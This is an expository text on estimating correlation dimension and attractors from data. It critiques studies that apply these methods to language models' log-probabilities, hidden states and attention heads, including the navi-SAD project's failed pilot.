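Random processes can have a low correlation dimension too. In a random walk through thousands of dimensions, with independent steps of length 1, the squared distance between two points is close to the number of steps between them. The pairs within a distance $\varepsilon$ are therefore those less than about $\varepsilon^2$ steps apart, so doubling $\varepsilon$ gives about four times as many pairs. The estimated dimension is 2, although the walk has no attractor and moves through all the available dimensions.

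Leaving out pairs that are close in time removes this artefact. A broader check uses *surrogate data*, artificial series with the same frequencies as the original but no other structure. Researchers make a surrogate by splitting the series into waves, shifting each wave by a random amount, and adding the waves up again. For a series of vectors, they shift all the entries by the same amount at each frequency, which preserves the correlations between entries. They then estimate the dimension of the original and of, say, 99 surrogates. The probability that the original has the lowest value by chance is 1 in 100.

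This control matters for hidden states because attention averages over earlier tokens. A running average of pure noise can look smooth and predictable, since neighbouring averages share most of their terms. An untrained network with the same architecture is a useful second control. Run on the same text, it shows which patterns come from the text and the architecture alone.

The amount of data also limits the result. A set of $N$ points forms about $N^2/2$ pairs. If the dimension is $d$, the fraction of pairs closer than a tenth of the attractor's width is about $10^{-d}$. To measure how the number of pairs changes over that range of distances, we need at least some pairs at the lower end. Ignoring the factor of 2, this requires

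$$N^2\,10^{-d}\ge 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\le 2\log_{10}N.$$

In 1992, Eckmann and Ruelle published a limit of $2\log_{10}N$ on the attractor dimension that can be estimated from $N$ data points. With 10,000 points the limit is 8, so an estimate near 8 may reflect the length of the record more than the system. Estimating the dimension of a 20-dimensional attractor would take ten billion points. Lyapunov exponents need more data because each point must have close neighbours of its own. This lowers the limit to $\log_{10}N$, or 4 for 10,000 points.

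In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii computed the dimension from lists of next-token log-probabilities. They had models read the first 20,000 tokens of 60 long philosophy articles. The average dimension was 6.31 for Qwen2.5-32B, 6.27 for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.56 for Falcon3-10B. These averages are below the limit of 8.6 for 20,000 points, although one article reached 9.31.

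The fits also use a narrow range of distances. Du and Tanaka-Ishii discard the smallest and largest counts, so with 20,000 tokens and a dimension of 6.5, the largest distance in the fit is only about three times the smallest. Almost any smooth curve looks fairly straight over such a short range. In another experiment, with texts of about 1,000 tokens, they report dimensions of up to 8.89, above the limit of 6. These numbers may still be useful for comparing texts, which is their main purpose in the study, but they can't establish the dimension of an attractor.

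Du and Tanaka-Ishii also repeated the calculation with delay vectors of three and five successive lists. At small distances, the curves had slopes similar to the original, which they take as evidence that a single list already contains enough information. The result rules out independent noise, because combining three independent lists would triple the dimension, but it doesn't rule out a slowly changing random process, since the delay vectors of a random walk still have dimension 2. The models' probabilities for highly repetitive texts had an average dimension of 1.83, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare their behaviour to a random walk. Shuffled words generally gave dimensions above 10, so word order affects the estimate, but shuffling also destroys the slow changes that surrogate data would preserve.

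Jaca and colleagues estimated the dimension of hidden states in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Apart from repeated tokens, the first layer's states resembled random vectors, while the last layer's states produced a curve that they consider consistent with low-dimensional chaos. This pattern broke down at a sampling temperature of 0.6. The context window held 3,096 tokens, which limits the dimension that can be estimated from a single trajectory to about 7. Jaca and colleagues treat the dimension as a sign of structure rather than a precise value.

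The study also includes *recurrence plots*, which mark every pair of moments at which the hidden states are close. In the last layer, many marks formed short diagonal lines, meaning that the hidden states for two stretches of text stayed close for a few tokens before separating. Chaotic systems produce such short lines because nearby trajectories separate. A running average of noise also produces them, because two averages that match closely continue to do so while most of their terms stay the same. The comparisons with random vectors and with the first layer don't control for this averaging, and the study has no comparison with surrogate data or an untrained network.

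### The navi-SAD project

Project Navi's navi-SAD applies delay vectors to a language model more directly. At each step of generation, it computes every attention head's output twice, once with the usual softmax and once with linear attention, a simpler formula for the weights. The angle between the two outputs gives one number per head. For each head, the tool classifies every three successive numbers by their rank order, which gives six possible ordinal patterns. The *permutation entropy* measures how evenly these patterns occur.

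Project Navi describes this as reconstructing an attractor. But the theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli guarantees a reconstruction from three readings only if the attractor's dimension is below 1.5, which includes a closed curve but not the Lorenz attractor. Reducing each delay vector to one of six patterns also discards most of its information.

Project Navi's *Closed Case Study* (2026) reports a pilot study that looked for differences between correct and incorrect answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model answered 28 of 40 questions correctly and 9 incorrectly, and 3 answers were unclear. In 338 of the 1,024 heads, the entropy of the two groups differed by more than half a standard deviation in at least three versions of the analysis. With such small groups, chance alone would put about 200 heads past that threshold in any single version. When the project shuffled the labels, a count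 this high was not unusual ($p=0.25$).

With 400 questions, no attention head passed the test. There was a weaker pattern, with 83 percent of the differences sharing the same sign, but most differences in the pilot had the opposite sign. The pattern also disappeared when Project Navi compared answers of similar length ($p=0.96$). The two attention formulas diverge as a text gets longer, so longer answers score differently whether or not they are correct. The project published these failures and dropped the claim.

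The main validation test has not produced a result yet. Project Navi's *Open Problems* (2026) proposes running Mistral-7B on sequences generated by five to ten hidden Markov models whose belief states form fractals of known dimension. Attention heads in layers 15 to 21 should have higher permutation entropy when the fractal dimension is higher, and the correlation has to survive a shuffling test. Project Navi says it would have to reassess the theory if the test failed. The May 2026 copy of its status page, *navi-SAD* (2026), lists the test as in progress, and no later result seems to be available.

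The plan fixes a prediction in advance and allows it to fail. However, it includes patterns of up to seven readings in sequences of about 256 tokens, while the project's own rule requires at least 1,440 windows for patterns of six readings and 10,080 for patterns of seven. With only five sources, a head also has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them correctly by luck. One or two of the 224 heads in layers 15 to 21 would probably do so, though the shuffling test should detect this.

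It would not detect a difference in how predictable the sources are. If the sources with higher fractal dimensions also produce more random tokens, that alone may make the heads' outputs more irregular, and permutation entropy would rise without any reconstruction. Choosing sources with the same randomness per token but different fractal dimensions would separate the two explanations.
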